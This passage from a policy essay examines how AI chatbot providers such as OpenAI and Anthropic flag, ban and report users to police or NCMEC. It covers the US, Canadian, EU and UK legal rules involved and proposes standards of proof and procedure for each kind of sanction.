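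The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, whom the company expects to read the surrounding conversation. The replies might show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT had urged him to get help and he had carried on. With only his messages, neither the investigators nor his lawyer can establish whether he was writing a story.

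Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within about six weeks. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account based on press coverage, describes one of the cases. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the police at nine the following Tuesday. He told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

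The delay of more than three days is hard to explain. If Anthropic thought the threat was credible, it waited through a weekend to report it, and if it wasn't sure, it has not said what changed by Tuesday. The threat was also against the company's own leader. That doesn't make the report wrong, but it makes the case weak evidence of how Anthropic treats threats against strangers.

The second user, a 30-year-old woman in Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida, and that she told investigators she used Claude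 like a diary.

Her explanation is relevant to whether she meant to frighten anyone, because people don't usually threaten someone in a diary. It is less relevant to whether she was dangerous, since a diary can record a real plan. The company's reviewer wants to know whether somebody may get hurt, while a court has to decide whether she committed a crime by typing the words.

These outcomes don't show how good the companies' judgement is. The analyst's plea establishes that he made threats, not that he would have carried them out, and the San Francisco man might have been joking or changed his mind after the police called. Afterwards, a referral that prevented a murder looks much like one about somebody who would never have acted. But when a company doesn't report a user who goes on to attack people, the failure is public, so after Tumbler Ridge a company would need unusual discipline to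 avoid reporting too much.

Brinsa mainly objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users. The company says in its policies that it may report them, but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to flagged conversations it doesn't report. OpenAI has published more about its process, but its policy doesn't require a target, a weapon or a date, which leaves much to the reviewer's judgment.

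### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Companies make far more reports about child sexual abuse than about violence. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to NCMEC's hotline, the CyberTipline. NCMEC's staff review the reports and forward them to the police. The number of people involved is smaller because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image and also counts follow-up reports, according to one of its earlier half-yearly reports.

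Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the same six months. Besides the 12,614 hash matches and 2,018 classifier flags, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 193 reports about other concerns, such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. It gives no source for the remaining 254 reports.

After a hash match, an investigator mainly has to find out who uploaded the file, as in Brillhart's case, but a classifier flag also leaves doubt about whether the image is abuse material. If Anthropic's classifier were right 72% of the time, as fal found for the surest flags from OpenAI's tool, and nobody checked the flags, about 565 of the 2,018 reports would concern images that were not abuse material. Anthropic's rate could be much better or worse, and the company doesn't say whether a person checks flags before it reports them.

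Classifier reports may nevertheless be more urgent than reports of known images. A new image may show a child who is still being abused, whereas a known one can circulate for decades after the abuse. A hotline that ignored unconfirmed images would miss some of the children it could still help. This is a strong reason to act on classifier flags quickly, and an equally strong reason to have a trained person review them first, so that officers don't spend time on innocent family photographs.

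OpenAI sets a higher bar for reporting users than for banning them. It bans users who try to make ChatGPT write sexual stories about minors but, according to its 2025 description, reports them to NCMEC only when apparent abuse material is involved. When someone uploads or requests abuse material, OpenAI says its child safety team reports every instance and immediately bans the account.

### The American duty to report

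American law gives companies much less choice about reporting child sexual abuse material than about reporting violence. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online service with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024, a service with at least 100 million monthly users has faced a fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. The law also shields companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make, so a company that is unsure takes less legal risk by reporting than by staying silent.

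Companies have to report only what they know about, and the law doesn't require them to search. OpenAI and Anthropic scan uploads by choice. The law leaves scanning voluntary partly because of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If Congress ordered companies to scan, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as government agents and needed warrants.

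The Fourth Amendment is also why it matters whether a person at the company has looked at a flagged file. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), freight company employees had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that federal agents could repeat that search without a warrant because they would learn nothing the employees hadn't already learned. But the employees' search did not entitle the agents to go further. Courts now have to decide what counts as going further when software, rather than an employee, has examined a file.

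In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images in an email to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. An officer then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the government, holding that the officer had exceeded Google's search because he saw what the images showed, whereas Google had passed on only a general label. Courts on the other side of the split described earlier reason that an officer who opens such a file learns almost nothing new, because a reviewer has already viewed an identical one.

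That reasoning doesn't apply to classifier flags, because nobody has seen the new image or an identical copy, so an officer who opens it is the first person to find out what it shows. The D.C. Circuit has declined to extend the permission from exact matches to similar files, and a prediction about an unknown file is even less like an exact match. The police can apply for a warrant, but a judge would have to decide whether the flag makes a crime probable enough, and the company may not have published how often its flags are right.

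If a company's reviewer has already looked at a file, the police can open it without a warrant. American law therefore encourages human review before a report, although it doesn't require it. This burdens the reviewers, who have to look at images of child abuse all day.

### Photographs for a doctor

Human review may not be enough to prevent a mistaken report, as two fathers learned in 2021. The New York Times reported their cases in August 2022. One of them, in San Francisco, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Two days after the father took the photographs, Google disabled his account. The pictures were new, so they could not have matched the hashes of known abuse images. Google's classifier had flagged them as possible new abuse material, and Google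 reported him to NCMEC.

The San Francisco police obtained warrants for the father's search history, location history, messages and photographs, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The Houston police cleared a second father, who had also taken pictures for a doctor. Google refused to restore either account. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the San Francisco photographs and had later found another video in the account that they considered a problem.

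A person at Google did examine the picture, but the innocent explanation was in the messages to the doctor, so checking the score or the image again would not have revealed it. Reviewers of chatbot conversations may have more context, because a parent who uploads such a photograph to ChatGPT will usually ask what the rash is. If the company shows the reviewer the conversation as well as the image, she has the explanation that Google's staff lacked.

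The fathers' cases also show that police clearance does not automatically undo a ban. The officers had far more information than Google and firmly cleared the fathers, but Google kept the bans in place.

### Should the law require companies to report violence?

American law allows companies to report possible violence but doesn't require them to. The Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose a user's messages if it believes that an emergency threatens someone with death or serious injury. Canadian law has also left the decision to companies, and the Premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called it unacceptable that they decide alone.

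Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients. She thinks no institution should set its own threshold for reporting when a mistake could be catastrophic. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also favours mandatory reporting, because the people who run the safety systems also profit from the product. If true, the allegations in the September lawsuits would be an example of this conflict of interest, and a legal duty to report would at least have given the investigators a rule to cite.

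In the Tarasoff case in the 1970s, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient may seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The comparison with health professionals is limited, because a therapist has met the patient, often many times, and can ask more questions, while a reviewer has only a stranger's transcript. Bank staff are a closer match because they also judge people from records, but banks file millions of reports a year in the United States, and most of those reports don't lead to a police visit.

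Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that regulation would prevent such attacks, because the causes of an atrocity are often unclear. He also worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them most. Someone who expects a visit from the police may stop describing his violent thoughts to a chatbot that would have encouraged him to see a doctor. Nobody has measured how often that happens, though the analyst and the diary writer evidently weren't deterred.

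A duty to report would also give companies the same incentives as the child-abuse law if it punished them for failing to report but not for reporting by mistake. A company would then be safest reporting anything that could later be used against it in court. In the invented example above, it would move towards reporting all 2,000 accounts, which would add reports on the last two attackers and on 998 harmless people.

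Canada's government proposed a milder approach on 10 June in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to publish guidelines on when operators "should notify" the RCMP of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. This standard is lower than OpenAI's in two ways. It doesn't mention imminence, and it requires only suspicion, which the bill treats as weaker than belief. Social networks could hide some content on suspicion, but they would need reasonable grounds to believe before keeping it hidden.

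The standard would guide companies without binding them. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* notes that the bill requires operators to publish their policies and statistics but imposes no duty to report. Chatbot companies would have to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications they made, and which agencies received them. They would also have to tell the commission about the circumstances, but leave those out of the public version. OpenAI's figure of 200 would then come with some of the detail that Rijo found missing. The bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content.

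It also has a measure that doesn't involve the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. This suits an uncertain flag because a novelist would lose a minute, and somebody in trouble would be offered help without getting a police record.

British Columbia's attorney general says the bill falls short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The founder of an AI safety group says the bill's effect depends on details still to come (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). JCCF (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that vague duties on chatbots will encourage companies to censor too much, and would rather the police enforced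 the existing criminal law.

The bill's details may take a while to settle. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, writes that the government has left dozens of key issues to later regulations, and the committee studying the bill planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. At the end of November, the responsible minister, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill before the committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Parliament had not passed the bill as of 5 December.

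If MPs turn the guidelines into a duty to report, they will have to decide what triggers it. If every flag did, the police would receive thousands of mistaken reports. Requiring a report only after a reviewer finds a serious risk would be much more accurate, but a company could avoid the duty by letting software ban people without anyone reading their conversations. In June 2025, such a company would have banned the Tumbler Ridge account just as OpenAI did, and would have had no duty to report it.

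## What does the law require of providers?

In the United States, the law does little to stop a provider from banning a user over a classifier flag. The Constitution requires governments, but not private companies, to give people due process, which includes notice of an accusation and a chance to answer it. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by the media group PragerU against YouTube, holding that running a huge service open to the public doesn't make a company part of the government. That case was about free speech, but the right to due process has the same limit.

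A banned American user therefore has to rely mainly on her contract, which the company wrote. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 let it close an account if it determined that the user had broken its rules or could cause harm. They capped most claims at $100 or what the user had paid over the past year, whichever was more, and sent most disputes with American users to arbitration. Under that cap, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, even if she had lost work worth more.

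Lawsuits over closed social media accounts have mostly failed. Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer, sued Twitter after it permanently banned her in 2018 for her posts about transgender women. A California appeals court ruled against her in 2021. It relied partly on section 230, a federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. It also relied on Twitter's terms, which allowed the company to suspend accounts for any reason or none.

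Teatotaller, a New Hampshire café, sued Facebook for deleting its Instagram account, which it blamed on an algorithm. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court let the case continue because the judges couldn't tell from the complaint alone whether section 230 blocked the café's claim for breach of contract. They did not decide whether Facebook had treated the café badly.

A provider's promises matter more than they used to. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that section 230 didn't protect Meta from a claim that it had broken its promise to act against scam advertisements. By the same reasoning, a provider that promised to have a person review every ban might have to do so, which gives companies a reason to say only that a person "may" review it. It is also unclear how far section 230 covers a chatbot provider that closes an account over private conversations, since those conversations haven't been published.

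Federal consumer law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive their customers, so a provider that advertised human review and didn't carry it out would risk enforcement. Users can't sue under that law themselves, but many states have consumer laws that allow private suits. These laws don't require companies to offer human review.

State laws that create a right to appeal tend not to cover bans from AI services. A Texas law from 2021, which has been in litigation ever since, requires the largest social networks to explain why they removed a post and to hear appeals, but it covers services on which people mainly communicate with one another. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 provided for appeals against automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, but not on access to a chatbot.

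German judges have read similar contracts very differently. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down Facebook's terms on deleting posts and blocking accounts. It accepted that Facebook could ban legal speech, but said the company had to commit to telling users in advance about a planned account block, giving the reason, and reconsidering after they replied. The court derived these requirements, which are close to due process, from the law on unfair contract terms.

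### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turned some of these protections into general rules for online services. Its duties increase with the type of service. In the Council of the EU's text of the Act, a hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the information available to the public. These are the articles that bear most on flags:

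| Article | What the provider must do | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its moderation in its terms, including automated decisions and human review, and respect users' fundamental rights when enforcing them | All services under the Act, including search engines |
| 17 | Give the user reasons for a restriction | Hosting services |
| 18 | Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Hosting services |
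| 20 | Hear complaints free of charge, under qualified staff | Online platforms |
| 21 | Cooperate with an outside dispute body | Online platforms |
| 23 | Warn and then suspend users who often provide clearly illegal content | Online platforms |

Small companies are exempt from the last three duties unless their platform is very large.

If a hosting service suspended or closed the account of somebody like the recruiter because of what she provided, Article 17 would require it to give her its reasons by the time the restriction took effect. It would have to name the rule, explain how she broke it, and set out the facts it relied on, so "Cyber Abuse" alone would not be enough. It would also have to disclose whether it used automated means to detect the content, and whether it used them to make the decision.

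A company can still keep some of its methods secret, because its explanation only has to be as precise as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The article also covers only restrictions based on information the user provided. A company that closed an account because of a suspicious payment or a banned roommate could therefore argue that the article did not require an explanation, even though flags like these most closely resemble the gatecrasher statistics.

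**Threats to life.** Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Unlike OpenAI's standard for referrals, the article doesn't mention imminence. A classifier flag might be enough to raise suspicion, but it is hard to say that a company is "aware" of a conversation that only software has read. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

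The service must pass on "all relevant information available". In a case like the Brazilian farmer's, this would presumably include the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages.

**Complaints.** Article 20 requires an online platform to let users complain for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. The instant rejections that some ChatGPT users described in June would be hard to reconcile with this rule, if it applied to their cases. But Article 20 regulates only complaints, so it leaves a platform free to ban people on a flag alone, as long as a person is involved when they object.

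**Repeated violations.** Article 23 comes closest to regulating bans. Before suspending someone for frequently providing clearly illegal content, a platform must warn them and assess their case individually. It must consider how many illegal items they provided, what share of their total these made up, how serious the items were and, where possible, what the person intended. The share matters for heavy users, because thirty illegal items among 10,000 are much weaker evidence of misuse than thirty among 40. But this article would rarely apply to chatbot companies, which mostly ban people for breaking company rules, not laws.

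### Is a chatbot a platform?

Whether banned chatbot users have these rights depends on how the law classifies chatbots, which is still unsettled. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts and users expect to find their old conversations. They cite Hacker and colleagues, who think the definition doesn't fit because the model, not the user, produces the text. This seems a weak objection when applied to bans, since companies ban people largely for what they typed.

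Private conversations don't make ChatGPT an online platform, because the public can't see them. Lorente and Gardhouse think it qualifies as one because of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish in a searchable catalogue. OpenAI could reply that the catalogue falls under the exception that the Act's definition of a platform makes for some minor features of a larger service.

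Suppose two users in France lose their accounts, one for publishing a GPT that helps with fraud and the other for a private conversation about fertiliser. The first user can make a good case for a right to a complaint procedure and an outside review. The second probably has a right to be told why she lost her account, but the Act may not entitle her to have a person consider her complaint.

The companies' reports don't resolve this. OpenAI's report for 2025 lists ChatGPT itself as a covered service and states that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without specifying which. Anthropic treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act, and the overview of its report doesn't list them. A Claude user in the EU who loses her account therefore can't easily find out whether Anthropic thinks it owes her an explanation.

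The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to the end of September. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

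ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't give banned users a right of appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms, not search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and hasn't decided whether it will ever designate the chat function separately. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks even without a separate designation.

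If they are right, the designation could help banned users indirectly. OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights, and mistaken bans plausibly affect freedom of expression. Approved researchers will also be able to request data to study these risks. With a random sample of bans, they could estimate how many are wrong, which nobody outside the company can do now.

### What the outside dispute bodies have found

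Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can challenge a platform's decision before an independent body certified by a national regulator. The service is free or nearly free for the user, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven such bodies in September 2026.

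Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) contains the latest large set of figures, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads. It received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit, and made over 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In the 2,907 cases where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

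The figures for banned accounts are much less impressive. Users sent over 14,000 requests about suspensions, and more than 5,000 were eligible, but the centre reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of these and overturned about 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. In nearly all the other eligible cases, the platform didn't send the material that had led to the ban, so the centre decided in the user's favour by default. These default decisions show only that the platform failed to provide evidence. They made up 72% of the centre's decisions across all types of dispute.

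The 35% covers only people who complained, so, like Anthropic's overturn rate, it doesn't estimate how many bans are wrong. Platforms may also find it easier to send the content in clear cases, which would push the figure down. With fewer than 150 cases, chance alone could move it by about eight points either way.

The centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. This method works well when a single post is the problem, but it would work badly for some flagged users, such as one banned for a pattern of behaviour over three months or one whose roommate typed the message.

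Another body, the Berlin-based User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives a figure of 72.1% for the cases that User Rights examined on their substance. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is valuable. Platforms pay the bodies' fees whoever wins, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that this system rewards bodies for handling many cases, when its purpose was to improve quality.

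Winning a complaint doesn't always help the user. At TikTok, 69% of people who complained to User Rights got what they wanted, either because TikTok reversed its decision early or because it followed User Rights' decision. At Meta's platforms the figure was below 7%. Complaining directly to the company can also be difficult. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly over its complaints system. Meta's promises to simplify that system became binding only on 30 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026), and Meta has another four months to carry them out.

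A banned chatbot user might not find an out-of-court dispute body willing to take her case. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine bodies, none of which mentions chatbots. A Hungarian body accepts all types of disputes, but only in Hungarian, and a Slovak one accepts disputes about any online platform's terms. She could try either, though the provider could argue that it doesn't run a platform.

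The most serious accusations may be the hardest to contest. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts. A father accused over photos he took of his child for a doctor would have to take his dispute to another body or to court.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to any company that handles personal data about people in the EU, whether or not a chatbot counts as a platform. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a "similarly significant" way. Only individuals have this right, so a company that lost its account couldn't use it.

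The leading ruling concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, and it gave her only a general outline. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency merely prepared a decision the bank made. The German court hearing her case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

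The same reasoning could apply to a reviewer who approves flags without reading the conversations. If she confirms nearly all of them, a court could treat the flag as the decision even though an employee approved it. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that she relied on the score. A careful reviewer would also confirm nearly all exact hash matches, because nearly all of them are right. At the example service, where only 8% of flagged users are misusers, a careful reviewer would reject most flags, so one who confirmed 95% of them would almost certainly be following the classifier.

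In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had checked the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and that Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

**How serious must the effect be?** The Uber drivers had lost their income, so the effect on them was significant. Losing a chatbot is often less serious. In their guidelines, European regulators consider whether a decision has a lasting impact, excludes people, or strongly affects their circumstances or choices. By those criteria, a permanent ban would probably count for a freelancer who has built her business on the service, but probably not for someone who opened a free account last week and has barely used it.

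The threshold for a "significant" effect under Article 22 of the GDPR may not be very high. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied the article to X, which had made Danny Mekić's account harder to find after its software wrongly linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. The post was about the EU's plans to detect child sexual abuse material. Mekić kept his account, but the court found the effect significant because he used the account for his work. A ban from a service that stores a year of somebody's work seems at least as serious.

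Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the user, that she has explicitly agreed to, or that the law authorises. A provider could argue that it can't run a chatbot for millions of people without automated bans. But if it relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the user obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Even if it can't have a human review every ban, it would be difficult to argue that it can't do so for the few that people appeal.

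In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. The provider would then have much less need to argue from scale, but the user would keep her right to a human review afterwards.

Users can also demand an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check owed her an understandable explanation of how it had actually used her data. If the company claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to a regulator or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests. This procedure would suit classifier flags well, because a judge could see how the classifier works without the company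 showing misusers how to evade it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain rewrote its inherited version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who only clicks "approve" shouldn't be enough to avoid these duties. These are probably the newest rights a banned chatbot user could invoke, although she would first have to show that losing the service affected her significantly.

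The Online Safety Act 2023 adds a narrower right. Services on which users can encounter each other's content must accept complaints from people banned over content the service considers illegal. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that these services include chatbots that let users share what they make with others, while a purely private chatbot that doesn't search the web can fall outside the Act. OpenAI publishes information on how it complies with the Act. A novelist banned for violent but legal fiction couldn't use this right, because the provider would have accused her of breaking its rules, not the law.

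## What proof and procedure should each sanction require?

The law leaves providers a good deal of freedom, so each company has to decide for itself how sure it should be before it sanctions someone. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is a misuser, given everything the company knows about her. Let $B$ be the benefit of sanctioning a misuser and $C$ the harm of sanctioning an innocent user. On average, a sanction does more good than harm if

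$$p \times B > (1 - p) \times C$$

which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of $C$ to $B$. If a wrongful sanction does a tenth as much harm as a correct one prevents, the company should act whenever $p$ is above 9%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful sanction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%, which roughly matches the English jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

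$B$ also depends on what the company would do instead of banning the user. Suppose that on the example service, a missed misuser does $5,000 of harm and a wrongful ban does $1,000. If the alternative is to do nothing, the threshold is again about 17%. But the company could pause the account while somebody reads the conversation. Suppose the review costs $10, reviewers are right 95% of the time, and a short pause does negligible harm.

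| Policy for a flagged user | Expected loss | Loss at $p$ = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $5,000p$ | about $410 |
| Ban on the flag | $1,000(1 - p)$ | about $920 |
| Pause, review, then decide | $10 + 50(1 - p) + 250p$ | about $80 |

Reviewing does the least harm when $p$ is between about 1% and 78%. Above 78%, banning on the flag alone does less harm, because review would protect few innocent users and reviewers would mistakenly clear one misuser in twenty. If reviewers were right 99% of the time, that threshold would rise to 94%. The calculation leaves out deterrence and the lawful use that people give up, which Kaplow would include.

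### Errors that nobody should trade

The formula treats a wrongful ban as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh, so it could justify banning anybody without any evidence. If stopping one misuser were worth more than 10,000 wrongful bans, the threshold would fall below 0.01%, which is the share of misusers among all users of the example service.

A defender of the formula could reply that if misuse were that dangerous, the company should withdraw the dangerous ability from everyone. This seems right, but the formula omits that banning someone for misuse, unlike withdrawing a feature, accuses that person of wrongdoing.

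A plausible form of the opposite position is that each person has a claim to certain protections before anyone does the calculation. It has to accept that mistakes will harm some innocent people, because every rule for banning people makes some mistakes. Before accusing a user, a company might need to gather evidence about what she did, let her answer it, and believe the accusation. The last requirement would put the threshold for a ban at 50% or higher, whatever the formula gives. For every misuser it banned at $p$ = 20%, a company would also tell four innocent people that they had broken the rules.

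These protections also cause harm, and some of it falls on victims of misuse. Someone who cares only about total harm will see no reason for a floor of 50% when the formula gives 17%. The two views lead to the same decision in most cases, though, because a company that can review accounts cheaply rarely needs to ban anyone it thinks is probably innocent.

### The test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts decide how much procedure a decision needs by weighing what the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much an added safeguard would help, and what burden the safeguard would put on the public. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In 1972, a state agency decided that Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his federal disability payments stopped. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first, as the Supreme Court had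 held for welfare payments in 1970. The Court ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough.

The test doesn't bind private companies, but its questions are sensible ones to ask about any sanction. Eldridge lost his case, yet he had received more procedural protection than OpenAI or Anthropic promises a banned user. The agency told him in writing why it expected to stop his payments and let him respond before it decided. People in his position could also see their files, and anyone who later won received the payments they had missed. A company that reverses a ban can refund the subscription, but that doesn't make up for a month of lost work.

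Powell thought written procedures were enough for disability decisions because they mostly rest on medical reports, while welfare decisions often depend on whether somebody is telling the truth. Flags differ in a similar way. The text usually shows what a message asks for, but if the dispute is about whether the recruiter's jobs were real, the company has to ask the user.

The opinion also holds that procedures should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A company could therefore use different procedures for different accusations. It might close spam accounts automatically if audits showed that these closures were nearly always correct, but review every account flagged for hacking. Security workers are rare among all users but common among those flagged for hacking. If the company judged its procedure by average accuracy across all bans, it would miss that most of the mistakes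 fall on security workers.

Eldridge's supporters pointed to how often officials reversed decisions on appeal, a rate that ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions one counted. The Court called such figures relevant but not controlling. Anthropic's figures on appeals have the same ambiguity.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected to the majority's assumption that a disabled worker would lose little by waiting. Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed. An AI company knows even less about what a user stands to lose. Its records may show that a user has a $20 subscription, but not that her thesis is due on Friday. This is a good reason to let suspended users download their work immediately, unless the work is dangerous or illegal.

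### Safeguards for five sanctions

The table shows the proof and procedure that the arguments support for each sanction. The time limits are judgements about what is workable, and a company could reasonably choose somewhat different ones.

| Sanction | Proof needed | Who must look | Notice | Appeal | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked reply | A flag, even if most such flags are wrong | Nobody | On the spot | A button for reporting mistakes | Ends with the request |
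| Pause | A flag, if waiting would be risky | One person, during the pause | At once, naming the rule | The reviewer reads the user's reply | Lapses after three days unless the reviewer extends it |
| Ban | Above 50%; about 90% if a milder measure would work nearly as well | One person, who reads the conversation | The rule and the messages, before the ban if that is safe | A new person with power to reverse the ban | Answer within two weeks |
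| Ban on a whole company | About 90% that cutting off the suspected member isn't enough | A reviewer and a senior colleague | To an administrator, before the ban if that is safe | A contact who can restore access | Answer within one day |
| Referral about violence | A serious risk, which may be far below 50% | Two people, one trained to assess threats | Once it can't endanger anybody | The company sends the police a correction | Decide within hours |

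Reviewing a blocked reply would take a person longer than the user needs to reword the question, so review would add work but almost no protection. Telling the user about the block takes almost no effort.

**Pauses.** A pause is justified only if it is short. If a three-day pause turns into three weeks because the queue is long, the user has in effect been banned without review. An automatic expiry date prevents this by putting the burden of delay on the company instead of the user. The company could make an exception for accounts that pose a danger to life, but a person should have to review the account and confirm the danger.

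**Bans.** The 17% threshold assumes that the alternative to a ban is doing nothing. If tighter filters would prevent 90% of the misuser's harm, a ban adds only $500 of benefit, and the threshold rises to 67%. If they would prevent 98%, the threshold is 91%. (Both figures ignore the smaller inconvenience that tighter filters cause innocent users.) A ban is therefore easiest to justify when the user can misuse the service in ways that filters don't catch.

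People will disagree most about bans where the classifier is very accurate. If audits showed that 95% of one kind of flag were right, the calculation above would allow software to ban those users, assuming equally good reviewers. Anyone who thinks people have a claim to answer accusations would still want the user to have a chance to reply first. Even on that view, spam accounts are a plausible exception, since nobody is likely to answer separate notices to 100,000 accounts opened by a script.

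**Whole companies.** Banning a firm like Belo affects 60 people, almost none of whom are suspects. If each would lose $1,000 and cutting off the firm would prevent $5,000 of harm, the threshold is 92%. Cutting off only the suspected member usually prevents most of that harm, so the threshold for banning the whole firm is higher still. An employer can supervise its staff, so the incentive argument supports some pressure on the firm. A warning to the administrator with a deadline would probably provide most of that pressure while letting the firm keep working.

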